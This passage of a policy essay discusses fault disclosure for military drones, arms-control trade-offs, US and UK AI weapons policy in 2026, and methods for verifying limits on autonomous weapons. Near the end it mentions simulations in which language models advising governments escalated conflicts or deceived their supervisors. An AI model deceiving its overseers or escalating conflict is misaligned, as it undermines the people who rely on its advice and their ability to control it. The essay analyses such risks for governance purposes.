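Official statements can also seem inconsistent. When Bloomberg reported on the American targeting doctrine of April 2026, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine, as NDTV quotes it, raises the possibility that future war will require "completely autonomous systems". Both statements could be true, since one describes the present and the other a possible future. But Chinese or Russian planners deciding what to build for the 2030s would probably give more weight to the doctrine.

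An admission of failure is easier to believe than a claim of reliability, because it embarrasses the government that makes it and may help its enemies. But it can also provide an excuse for a deliberate attack. A navy that has announced that its drones sometimes attack boats that fire flares could wait for a flare and attack on purpose. If deliberate attackers imitated the fault half the time instead of one time in ten, the victim in the example should think the strike about 61 per cent likely to be deliberate, so the disclosure would have reassured it very little. A navy can reduce this suspicion by repairing the fault quickly or by grounding the drones until the fault is repaired. If it discloses a dangerous fault and keeps flying the drones for years without repairing it, it will look as if it wanted the excuse.

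Even a true and credible notice can fail to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was not heading for their territory. Similarly, in the strait, notice of the flares would not help much if it reached the rival's foreign ministry but not its boat crews.

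### The trade-off between transparency and vulnerability

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examined a more basic obstacle in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). If two rivals both build more weapons, each may end up no stronger relative to the other, and both will have spent the money. They would do better to agree on fewer weapons. But each needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure the other is not cheating, and the same information may show where those forces are weak. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement.

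Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' arms competition before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By their estimate, these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors were looking for banned weapons, and American intelligence used the inspections to learn about the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those services' sites. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even where it had no banned weapons to hide.

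The trade-off can also be put in a formula, though this one is much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's own model. Let *t* be the transparency that both sides allow, from 0 for complete secrecy to 1 for complete openness. *L* is what each side expects to lose through the other's cheating if it can see nothing, *V* is what it would lose if the other could see everything, and *S* is what it saves by making the agreement. Suppose that the first disclosures expose most of the cheating and few weaknesses, while the last ones do the reverse. An agreement is then worthwhile if

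$$L(1-t)^2 + Vt^2 < S$$

The left side is smallest when $t = L/(L+V)$, where it equals $LV/(L+V)$. An agreement is therefore possible only if

$$\frac{LV}{L+V} < S$$

With *L* and *V* both at 10 and *S* at 3, the left side is 5, so no level of transparency makes an agreement work. If *V* falls to 2, the left side is about 1.7 and both parties gain from an agreement that is 83 per cent transparent. If *L* falls to 2 and *V* stays at 10, an agreement works at 17 per cent transparency. A deal is therefore possible if either cheating or openness would do little harm.

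Vaynman's later article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), explains when the trade-off is mild. It disappears if each side can check the agreement from outside with its own satellites, because the satellites would photograph the bases anyway. When inspectors must enter a site, they threaten security less if the site contains no other secrets or the country's military is already fairly open. It also helps if both sides can confirm that the inspectors' instruments can record only what was agreed, though this may require the inspecting side to reveal how its instruments work. Better concealment makes the trade-off worse, because the other side has to see more to be confident that the agreement is being kept.

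Sometimes the trade-off has no technical solution because the same fact serves both purposes. Vaynman's example is an agreement that requires states to reveal where their military bases are, which also gives an enemy a list of targets. Similarly, knowing about the flares lets a sailor avoid an attack but also lets anyone else cause one.

For autonomous weapons, the trade-off is severe in one respect, because a satellite can see a drone but not its software. It is milder than in arms control in two other respects. First, disclosure alone does not restrict weapons, so the rival does not need proof of compliance, only enough information to avoid an accident or recognise one. Second, developers can often repair a fault in software, whereas an army cannot easily move its bases. A navy can disclose a repaired fault with little risk, though the rival then learns less about how the drone will behave.

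The items a navy could disclose also differ a great deal. These ratings are only rough judgements about the patrol drone:

| Item | Help in avoiding or recognising an accident | Help in defeating the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer's telephone number | High | None |
| Autonomy allowed in peacetime | High | Low |
| Patrol area and start date | High | Moderate |
| Test methods | Moderate | Low |
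| A fault in general terms | High | Moderate |
| The exact conditions that cause the fault | Slightly higher | High |
| The model and its training data | Low in a crisis | High |

A government could begin with the first four rows and still prevent some accidents. The fifth, disclosing the fault, is a closer decision because people could exploit it. If disclosure halves *q*, the chance that a mistaken attack leads to war, the overall risk falls unless exploitation more than doubles *p*, the chance of a mistaken attack.

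In peacetime the rival government has little reason to exploit the fault, since it would have to trick the drone into attacking the rival's own boats. A militia or faction that wanted a war might do so, so there is reason to warn the rival privately. Once a war has begun, the enemy has a strong reason to exploit the fault. The navy could therefore use different software settings in peace and war, and disclose only how the drone behaves in peacetime.

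### Capability reports and shared tests

In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed that governments tell each other in broad terms what their autonomous weapons can do and where they are deployed. Governments would also publish detailed reports on how the weapons performed, and give independent watchdogs access to command centres and journalists access to operations. One reason is that a battle between machines has few witnesses, so leaders may not learn that a weapon has performed badly and may overestimate it the next time.

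The proposal also includes agreed levels of autonomy, which would make the other disclosures easier to interpret. "Human in the loop" may describe a pilot who steers a drone by remote control, or an operator who presses a button without knowing why the software chose that target. If governments used the same scale, a rival would at least know which of these a government meant.

The published reports would come too late to help in the first hour after a mistaken attack. A watchdog in the command centre could confirm within that hour that nobody had ordered the attack. But the rival would have to trust the watchdog, and few militaries would let an outsider trusted by their enemy watch operations. The broad statements about capabilities and deployments are therefore the most practical part of the proposal for preventing accidental war.

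In 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggested a voluntary consortium in which governments would write common standards for testing AI weapons. A standard might specify how far a weapon's accuracy may fall in unfamiliar terrain, or which failures its developers must document after it is deployed. Each government would use its own staff to test its weapons, so it would not need to reveal their designs. Members would keep revising the standards as the technology changed, much as engineers revise internet protocols.

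This avoids much of the trade-off, because a rival learns that a weapon has passed a known test without learning how the weapon works. It might also suit governments such as Turkey's, which insisted in September that nobody would have to share source code or training data. The obvious weakness is that each government would assess its own weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but it is hard to see how it could if only national staff tested the weapons.

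A shared test would have some value even without outside checks. If the standard included a test of how weapons respond to warning shots and flares, every participating navy would at least have looked for faults in those responses. States would have to add such tests deliberately, since a weapon can identify targets very accurately and still react to a warning shot in a way that starts a war.

### An agreement on incidents with autonomous craft

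Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), which are voluntary steps that make states less likely to misread each other without limiting their arms. The measures include talks between scientists and between military officers, more openness about how states test AI, agreed markings for autonomous craft, and areas that such craft would not enter. They also include an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972.

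In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Under the 1972 agreement, ships watching the other side's ships had to keep a safe distance, and neither side was to simulate attacks by pointing weapons at the other. The navies used agreed signals and normally gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. They exchanged information about incidents through their naval attachés and met every year to discuss them. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet.

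An agreement for autonomous craft could require each one to carry a visible mark, keep a minimum distance from crewed ships, and turn away when it receives an agreed radio signal. It could also require owners to report any loss of control within an hour. Identification would help even with unarmed craft. In December 2016 the Chinese navy took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea as an American ship was about to recover it. China said its crew had picked up an unidentified device to protect shipping, and it returned the glider five days later. This explanation was weak because the Americans had radioed that the glider was theirs, but it would have been much harder to reject if no American ship had been nearby.

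The 1972 agreement relied on captains who could interpret the rules and did not want to be rammed. A drone needs the rules in its software, which could make its behaviour more consistent than a captain's but also easier to manipulate. If every drone turned away at the agreed signal, fishing boats with a cheap transmitter could drive a navy's drones out of the strait. The navy might accept this in peacetime, since it would lose a patrol but no lives, but it would want to switch off the response in a crisis.

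These rules reveal almost nothing about sensors or training data, so they largely avoid the trade-off between transparency and vulnerability. They are also useful to the people most likely to be involved in an accident, such as a patrol boat's crew. An incidents agreement is therefore a better starting point than general reports about AI, although it would not prevent a fault that nobody had discovered.

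### What weapons reviews reveal

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The protocol has 174 parties, but researchers usually find only about twenty states known to carry out these reviews systematically. The United States also reviews its weapons, although it has not joined the protocol.

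The protocol does not require states to publish anything about the reviews. Australia and Britain have described their procedures, but governments almost never publish the review of a particular weapon. Lawyers examine whether a weapon is lawful, not how a rival might react to it. A state could keep the legal advice secret and publish a short summary that included the weapon's peacetime limits and its behaviour near foreign forces. This would be new, but a serious review has to collect that information anyway.

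### American rules and the 2026 revision

The United States is unusually open about its general policy on autonomous weapons, and anyone can read the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials have to make but no major new limits, Breaking Defense reported. Foreign governments can read that senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Pentagon does not routinely announce which weapons they have approved.

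The directive is also vague about software changes. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, it requires officials to review a weapon again after a substantial update to its model, but it does not define "substantial" or say how often to re-examine a model that keeps learning. A rival that has read the directive therefore does not know whether a drone's test results still apply after its model changes.

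Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required its software teams to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This rule covers AI as a programming tool, but a similar record for a drone's recognition model would show when the model had changed. The navy could then tell a rival the date of the change without sharing the model.

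On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also notes. By mid-November there was no public sign of a new version. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) claims that a classified annex will set the rules on autonomous weapons. If that is right, other governments will lose some of the information they could get from the public text. Published annual reviews, by contrast, would let rivals follow how the policy changed.

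Other American documents have become harder to obtain. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018, according to NDTV. Foreign governments had to learn about the new doctrine's passages on autonomy from journalists. A government that wants to reassure its rivals would do better to publish such passages itself and explain what limits still apply.

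Congress can obtain information that the public cannot. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision that would make the Pentagon notify the defence committees within 30 days whenever it waived the directive's requirements. The notice would describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its duration, with a classified annex if necessary. This requirement might lower *p*, even though it would not inform a rival directly, because officials who have to justify a waiver to Congress may grant fewer of them.

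Auditors can disclose how carefully a military works without describing its weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results, which the auditors published on 14 October. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teams follow the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

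Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, some were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. Still, the figures show weak supervision, and disclosing them does little harm to security because they don't show how to defeat any weapon. A rival might worry on learning that some American projects may go unmonitored. But disclosure also gives Congress a reason to correct the problem, and a rival can believe these figures more easily than the Pentagon's own assurances.

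Faster approval could leave less to disclose. In a September 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials are to grant interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and must explain any rejection in a signed statement. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued the memo as a corrected copy in November. Quick approval is reasonable for a system that another service has already tested in the same role. But a weapon with interim approval has less evidence behind it, and it might first encounter a rival's aircraft before its testers finish their documentation.

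### British rules and international declarations

Britain published its rules on "dependable AI" in November 2024. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of an AI system and keep records throughout its life, and named officials are accountable for the decisions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think British guidance from that year provides a stronger basis than the American directive because it covers AI-specific audits, operator certification, and some decisions that commanders may not delegate to machines. But they say it leaves open how to validate a model that keeps adapting and where to set limits related to escalation. Those gaps matter for accidental war, but other governments can at least see them because the rules are public.

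The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is the closest thing to a common standard. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states promised to review their weapons legally, test them throughout their life cycles, document them well enough for auditors, and make it possible to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out these measures, but each state decides what is appropriate.

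Support for a similar set of principles was weaker in 2026. At the third international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a document with 20 principles. The United States and China declined to endorse it. One of the principles encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, as far as national security allows. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document, in Seoul in 2024.

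These declarations may help allies adopt similar procedures, and a ministry that has promised to document its tests may find more faults. But they do little to help two rivals in a disputed strait if one of them has not joined. A private exchange between the two navies would be more useful, even if it covered only patrol areas and telephone numbers.

### What companies disclose

Arms makers have a commercial reason to describe what their weapons can do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that Shield AI, for example, has disclosed the computing hardware its V-Bat drone needs for autonomous flight, including a processor capable of 100 trillion operations a second. They also cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition from 16 countries, and note that manufacturers and governments are often vague about how the AI chooses targets and whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in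 combat.

A rival gets a distorted picture of these weapons because it learns about their speed, range and autonomy from advertisements, and hardly anything about their error rates. Companies that sell language models often publish reports on the dangerous abilities and failures they found in pre-release tests. Buyers of weapons could ask for a similar report and publish a shortened version that leaves out any fault an enemy could exploit. Governments are the only lawful customers for most of these weapons, so they could make the report a condition of the contract.

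In early 2026 a contract dispute led Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to disclose doubts of this kind. The company supplied AI to the Pentagon on the condition that nobody used it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, arguing that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it did not plan to use the models in either way but that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. At the end of February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March.

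Anthropic disclosed a general judgement rather than test results for a weapon, so the dispute provides little evidence about the reliability of any particular drone. The company had an interest in appearing responsible, but it also risked losing government contracts, which makes its doubts more credible than a claim made only for publicity.

The memorandum NSPM-11 then forbade all such suppliers to disable a model the government has deployed unless the government approves, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The government has a good reason for this rule, since a company could otherwise switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault would have to persuade officials to act.

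According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. A cautious supplier might therefore keep its doubts private, even though the directive does not imply that a company would lose its contract for reporting a fault. The government could prevent this by promising in the contract not to penalise the supplier for reporting faults, and by requiring it to report them to the ministry's testers before the weapon goes on patrol.

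## How compliance could be checked

Suppose two rival navies have agreed that no autonomous weapon may carry more than 50 kg of explosive, and an inspector at one of their bases finds a missile with a 450 kg warhead. The agreement allows this missile only if a person has to choose each target. The inspector can weigh the missile in minutes, but it looks the same whether or not it can choose targets itself. A payload cap on autonomous weapons therefore works only if each navy can show that none of its weapons above the cap is autonomous.

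Lamberth and Scharre trace the difficulty of checking compliance to the difference between hardware and software. A weapon's size, weight and payload are easy to observe and hard to change, but its software is hidden. An inspector may be able to see the sensors, but a drone that a pilot steers by video needs much the same camera as one that finds its own targets.

### A cap on all uncrewed weapons

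States could avoid the problem by limiting all uncrewed weapons, whether a person or a computer chooses the target. The simplest such rule would ban all uncrewed armed vehicles. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for a group of researchers who want a ban on autonomous weapons, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) expect this rule to be straightforward to verify because most of these vehicles have no room for a crew. Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that the ability to carry weapons is usually visible from the outside, as a bomb bay, a machine gun, or attachment points under the wings.

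| Rule | What inspectors must establish | What states give up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg cap on autonomous weapons | The payload, and that a person must choose the targets of every heavier weapon | Heavy weapons that search for their own targets |
| 50 kg cap on all uncrewed weapons | The payload | Also heavy bombs on piloted drones, most cruise missiles and heavyweight torpedoes |
| Ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles | That the vehicle has a weapon and no crew | All armed drones, including small piloted ones |

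Altmann thinks it is too late for a complete ban, since about 40 countries own armed uncrewed aircraft and about 30 develop or make them. Under a cap on all uncrewed weapons, states would give up less than under a ban, but they would still give up some weapons that have little to do with the problem. A cruise missile that flies to a building someone selected the day before may be dangerous, but it will not mistake a fishing boat for a warship. Negotiators would have to decide how many such weapons to give up to make inspections easier.

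### Checking a payload

Under either cap, the owner would first declare its types of weapon, their numbers, bases and serial numbers, and their weight with and without a payload. European states have exchanged similar data about tanks and other heavy equipment since the end of the Cold War. Altmann notes that they supply photographs of each type and, for tanks, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. He would add the size of each uncrewed weapon.

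The owner would exhibit one weapon of each type. Inspectors would photograph and measure it so they could recognise others of the type and notice changes. They would weigh it empty and again with its warhead. If the treaty limited only the explosive, they would also need to weigh an unfilled warhead casing. On later visits they would pick weapons at random by serial number and repeat the measurements, so the owner could not prepare a few legal weapons for them to see.

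A radiation detector may identify a nuclear warhead when a scale cannot. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two had different warhead arrangements, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the casing, without opening the missile or learning how the warhead worked.

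Between visits, satellites can monitor weapons whose role shows in their shape. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, limited the long-range missiles and bombers of the United States and the Soviet Union. It exempted aircraft that looked like heavy bombers if they had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed they could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to give such features to the 31 Myasishchev bombers it used as tankers within six months of the treaty taking effect.

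For bombers already in service, a simpler visible difference was enough to distinguish those with long-range cruise missiles from those without. The United States later put a curved fairing on the wing roots of the B-52Gs that carried the missiles, so that Soviet satellites could count those aircraft. The fairing only marked the aircraft and played no part in launching missiles, so the Soviet Union had to trust that the other B-52Gs had not been secretly equipped with them.

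Wings too small to lift more than 50 kg are a functionally related difference between drones because they physically limit the payload, while a painted stripe is only a label. Autonomy can usually be indicated only by a label, since the feature that matters is in the software.

### Warhead swaps and farm drones

Even payload is harder to check on a drone than on a bomber. A study by Huisken examines why cruise missiles caused so much trouble in the SALT II talks. Nobody could reliably determine a cruise missile's range or warhead type from its appearance, its test flights, or what carried it. Many drones are designed to accept different payloads, so a crew could show inspectors a drone with a 20 kg warhead and fit a 100 kg one later that day.

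The treaty could limit what the drone is able to carry instead of what it is carrying. SALT II similarly defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. If either side had tested one missile beyond 600 km, every missile of that type counted as long-range. A similar rule for payload would prevent most payload swaps, but it would also restrict reconnaissance drones that carry heavy cameras. SALT II exempted unarmed pilotless aircraft if they looked different from cruise missiles, and each side promised not to convert long-range versions of either into the other.

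That promise covered a modest number of aircraft owned by two governments. Today farmers own hundreds of thousands of crop-spraying drones, some of which can lift 40 kg or more of liquid. A mechanic can replace the tank with a bomb release, and Ukrainian forces have used heavy drones of this kind as night bombers. No military declaration would list the farmers' drones, and inspectors could hardly visit every farm.

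Converted farm drones are a bigger problem for limiting war than for preventing accidental wars. They usually appear in large numbers after fighting has started, whereas the drones that patrol near a rival's warships in peacetime are mostly military models that a declaration could cover. The greater concern is that a navy might fit those military drones with heavier warheads as a crisis began. The treaty could require navies to keep heavy warheads in separate depots, several hours' drive from the drones, so that moving them would take time and satellite images might show the lorries.

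### Reading the software

Code inspection is the most direct check on autonomy and probably the least acceptable. Inspectors who found a routine that could fire without a human command would have proof of autonomy, but finding no such routine would prove much less. Wallach points out in Communications of the ACM that the difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be a few lines of code or a switch, which the owner could remove before an inspection and restore afterwards.

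An engineer may be able to read the code that determines whether a weapon waits for a command, but the learned model it uses to recognise targets may be opaque. Interpretability researchers try to translate such models into concepts people understand, but Fujimoto and Benz say the methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

The inspection would also reveal almost everything an enemy would want to know, including how to deceive the weapon. Altmann expects armed forces to reject such an inspection as far too intrusive.

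Lamberth and Scharre discuss several technical ways to check compliance. Software might one day confirm how another program behaves without revealing that program's code. A monitoring device on the weapon could alert inspectors to any change. Manufacturers could put the approved code on a chip that nobody can rewrite.

The last two remedies carry safety risks. Lamberth and Scharre warn that if a navy improved its software just before a conflict, the alert might look like evidence of cheating. Permanent code would prevent illegal updates, but it would also prevent the navy from fixing a fault such as a drone's reaction to signal flares, even though the rule was meant to make such faults less dangerous.

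### Sealed records of human commands

Gubrud and Altmann think it is virtually impossible to prove in advance that a weapon cannot attack on its own. They propose instead checking afterwards that a person ordered each attack. While an operator controls an armed drone, the control station would record what appears on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It would also record codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.

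A computer would then calculate a hash, a short code derived from the whole recording. Changing even one bit of the recording changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash. A device at the control station would store the hash with the time of the command and send both to a similar device on the drone. The device on the drone would also record when the weapon fired. Gubrud and Altmann call these devices "glass boxes" because their design would be public.

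The military would keep the recordings, and an international organisation would collect the hashes. Months later, when a recording no longer mattered to the fighting, the organisation could ask to see it. It might choose attacks at random or investigate a suspicious one. It would then recalculate the hash, and a match with the stored one would show that nobody had altered the recording.

The times matter too. If the operator gave the command at 14:03:07, it could have caused the drone to fire at 14:03:09, but not at 14:03:05.

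The hashes would reveal very little during a war because they are useless to a spy. The recordings would show something about sensors and tactics, but their owner could limit disclosure to selected parts, up to about a year later. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote attacks, and he considers a lack of political will the main obstacle.

A matching hash shows that nobody changed the recording after the glass box sealed it, but not that the recording was genuine. A state could feed in staged or computer-generated video. It could also evade the scheme by using unregistered weapons that have no glass box.

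A genuine human command may also involve no real judgement. Suppose five operators approve attacks by 200 drones within one minute, so that each approves 40 and has 1.5 seconds for each one. The records would show a person pressing a button every time, but an investigator could calculate how little time there was to think. Altmann suggests similar clues, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm with so many independent groups that it would need an unrealistic number of operators. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the draft CCW text for requiring oversight by a "responsible chain of command". Investigators could use sealed records to identify the people in that chain, but not to establish that they had understood the target.

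Loitering munitions are harder to check because they destroy their own glass box on impact. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, but jamming or hills may cut the link in the last few seconds. He acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work and that the ways of cheating need more study.

After an accidental attack, the government responsible has to show that nobody ordered it. Command records are poor evidence, because an officer could have given the order by another route. The drone's sensor log would be more useful. If a neutral party received a hash of the log within seconds of the attack, the government could not have invented the log afterwards, and a log in which the software classified a flare as a missile would support the government's claim that the attack was an accident. A deliberate attacker could still prepare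 a false log in advance, but it would have to match what the victim's cameras and radar recorded.

Altmann mentions that a trusted intermediary could hold hashes as a confidence-building measure before any treaty existed. He is referring to attacks by remotely controlled weapons, but the same arrangement would also suit autonomous patrols in peacetime, provided the owner released the log within hours rather than months.

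### Trials, radio links and computing limits

Observers could also watch the weapons at exercises. If a drone attacks a target by itself, they know it is autonomous, but if it waits for a command, it may still be able to attack without one. They could ask the owner to cut the radio link and see whether the attack continues, but the owner could select a harmless mode for the test. The test would also reveal how the drone responds to jamming.

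A development programme is harder to hide than a switch that makes a weapon autonomous. Gubrud and Altmann expect any powerful autonomous weapon to need extensive tests in autonomous mode, which they think a state would struggle to conceal. A treaty could therefore copy SALT II's rule about types. If a state had ever tested one weapon attacking by itself, every weapon of that type would count as autonomous and be subject to the cap. Intelligence agencies could then look for evidence of past tests instead of trying to discover what software each weapon was running.

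Navies would dislike the rule because it would apply the cap to missiles that they normally fire at targets a person has chosen. A state could also do much of the testing in simulation, or test the software on a light drone and later copy it to a heavy one. It would then have to go to war with a combination of software and drone that it had never tested, but it might take that risk.

Another rule could require every weapon above the cap to keep a working communications link and to abandon its attack if the link fails. A rival can detect radio signals without entering a base. Their presence is evidence that someone could intervene, but if they are encrypted, the rival cannot tell whether a person is giving orders or the software is sending routine reports. The absence of radio signals does not prove that a weapon is operating alone, because pilots steer many drones in Ukraine through a fibre-optic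 cable, which gives off no radio signal.

Requiring the weapons to maintain a communication link would make them easier to locate and jam, and an enemy could stop an attack by breaking the link. Few armies would accept that in war, but they would lose much less by it in peacetime, when an interrupted patrol is usually harmless.

Inspectors could check a limit on onboard computing by opening a drone and identifying its processor, which would reveal some of the drone's design but not its software. A drone with a weak processor cannot run a large recognition model, but it may still be able to find targets without a human, as the Harpy did with radars in about 1990. A strong processor doesn't prove that a drone is autonomous, because a remotely controlled drone may need one for navigation or video.

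Such a limit would also become outdated. Lamberth and Scharre report that between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, halved every nine months. A drone would only have to run a trained model, which takes far less computing power than training one. If that requirement fell at the same rate, a processor at the legal limit could, after three years, run software that had originally needed 16 times as much computing power.

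### Recent work on verifying AI agreements

Most recent research on verifying agreements about AI concerns large data centres rather than weapons. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and use.

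Inspectors can look for the data centres where developers train the largest models, which hold thousands of specialised chips and use a great deal of electricity. A model that recognises tanks needs much less computing to train, and the finished version can run on a small processor inside a drone. Inspecting data centres is therefore more promising for a large model that advises a headquarters than for a loitering munition.

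Fujimoto and Benz write specifically about military AI and are more pessimistic. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, but AI has no equivalent that would reveal a dangerous behaviour before it happens. They compare the problem to checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a formal verification system. Compliance with that treaty is hard to check because governments and private companies both work in biology, the necessary skills are widespread, and most of the research also has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to check because software is intangible and changes quickly.

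Fujimoto and Benz propose research on limiting and monitoring the computing that militaries use for AI. Limiting only armed forces would avoid some of the objections to controlling civilian AI. Such a limit would help only if more computing made a military system more dangerous, which they present as a hypothesis that needs testing.

States can still verify limits on hardware, such as a warhead's weight, if militaries deploy current language models. One paper therefore goes too far in claiming that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced in that case. It bases this claim on simulations in which models advising or representing governments escalated conflicts or deceived their supervisors. Those results are a good reason not to rely on a model's promises, but they don't affect checks on hardware. Altmann notes that an American commission on AI judged arms control for AI weapons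 "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for methods. That judgement is more accurate, though it too applies only to checks on software.

### What a random inspection can find

Inspectors do not need to examine every weapon. Suppose that a navy declares 500 drones and has illegally fitted 25 of them with heavier warheads. If inspectors examine 40 at random, the chance that they find at least one illegal drone is

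$$1-\frac{\binom{475}{40}}{\binom{500}{40}} \approx 0.88$$

The chance that all 40 drones in the sample are legal is the number of ways to choose 40 drones from the 475 legal ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 40 from all 500.

| Illegal drones among 500 | Chance that 40 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88% | 56 |
| 5 | 34% | 225 |
| 1 | 8% | 475 |

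Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread cheating but likely to miss a single hidden weapon. A small sample would not be enough for nuclear warheads, because a single violation could be disastrous. The navy would gain little, however, from putting somewhat heavier conventional warheads on so few drones that sampling missed them.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise an illegal drone when they examine it. That is reasonable if they only have to weigh a warhead. If they had to look for hidden software, and recognised it in one in ten of the illegal drones they examined, the chance of finding any of the 25 would fall from 88 to about 18 per cent. It would fall to zero if the navy reinstalled the legal software before the inspectors arrived.

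The other assumption is that the drones stay as the inspectors left them. Arms control experts call a rapid move from a permitted force to a prohibited one "break-out". If a heavier warhead required a stronger airframe, and the navy's workshop could rebuild five drones a day, the navy would need 100 days to convert all 500. Inspectors who returned after 30 days would find 150 illegal drones in the fleet, and a sample of 40 would almost certainly include at least one.

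Inspectors could report accurately on the software in 500 drones, but an update to all of them the night after the inspectors left would make the report useless. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that intrusive inspections will remain a weak option until states can solve this problem.

### Agreements without inspections

Many arms agreements have no routine inspections. According to Gubrud and Altmann, states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers, and weapons whose fragments are invisible to X-rays. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions require members to report on the stockpiles they are destroying and to punish violations at home. Members can investigate a suspected violation, and a network of private organisations regularly reports on who is complying.

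In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Better inspections would have made no difference to their decision, because they were worried about Russia rather than secret cheating by other members.

Wallach doubts that these bans are a good model for autonomous weapons. A landmine is easy to define, and after an explosion investigators can show that someone used one. But an army that uses a weapon's autonomous mode is likely to hide that it did so.

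His objection is much weaker against a payload limit. Craters, fragments and serial numbers can be good evidence of a warhead's size and type. A victim could often show that a drone carried more than 50 kg, even if it could not show that the drone had acted alone. This evidence would work very well for checking a cap on all uncrewed weapons, but a cap on only autonomous weapons would also require proof that the drone was autonomous.

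States can also use their own intelligence to check compliance. In SALT II, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of observation, and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. A joint commission discussed ambiguous cases. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Satellite monitoring worked because the treaty covered large objects such as missile silos and bombers. Satellites could also be used to count uncrewed ships and large aircraft, but not small drones in a warehouse.

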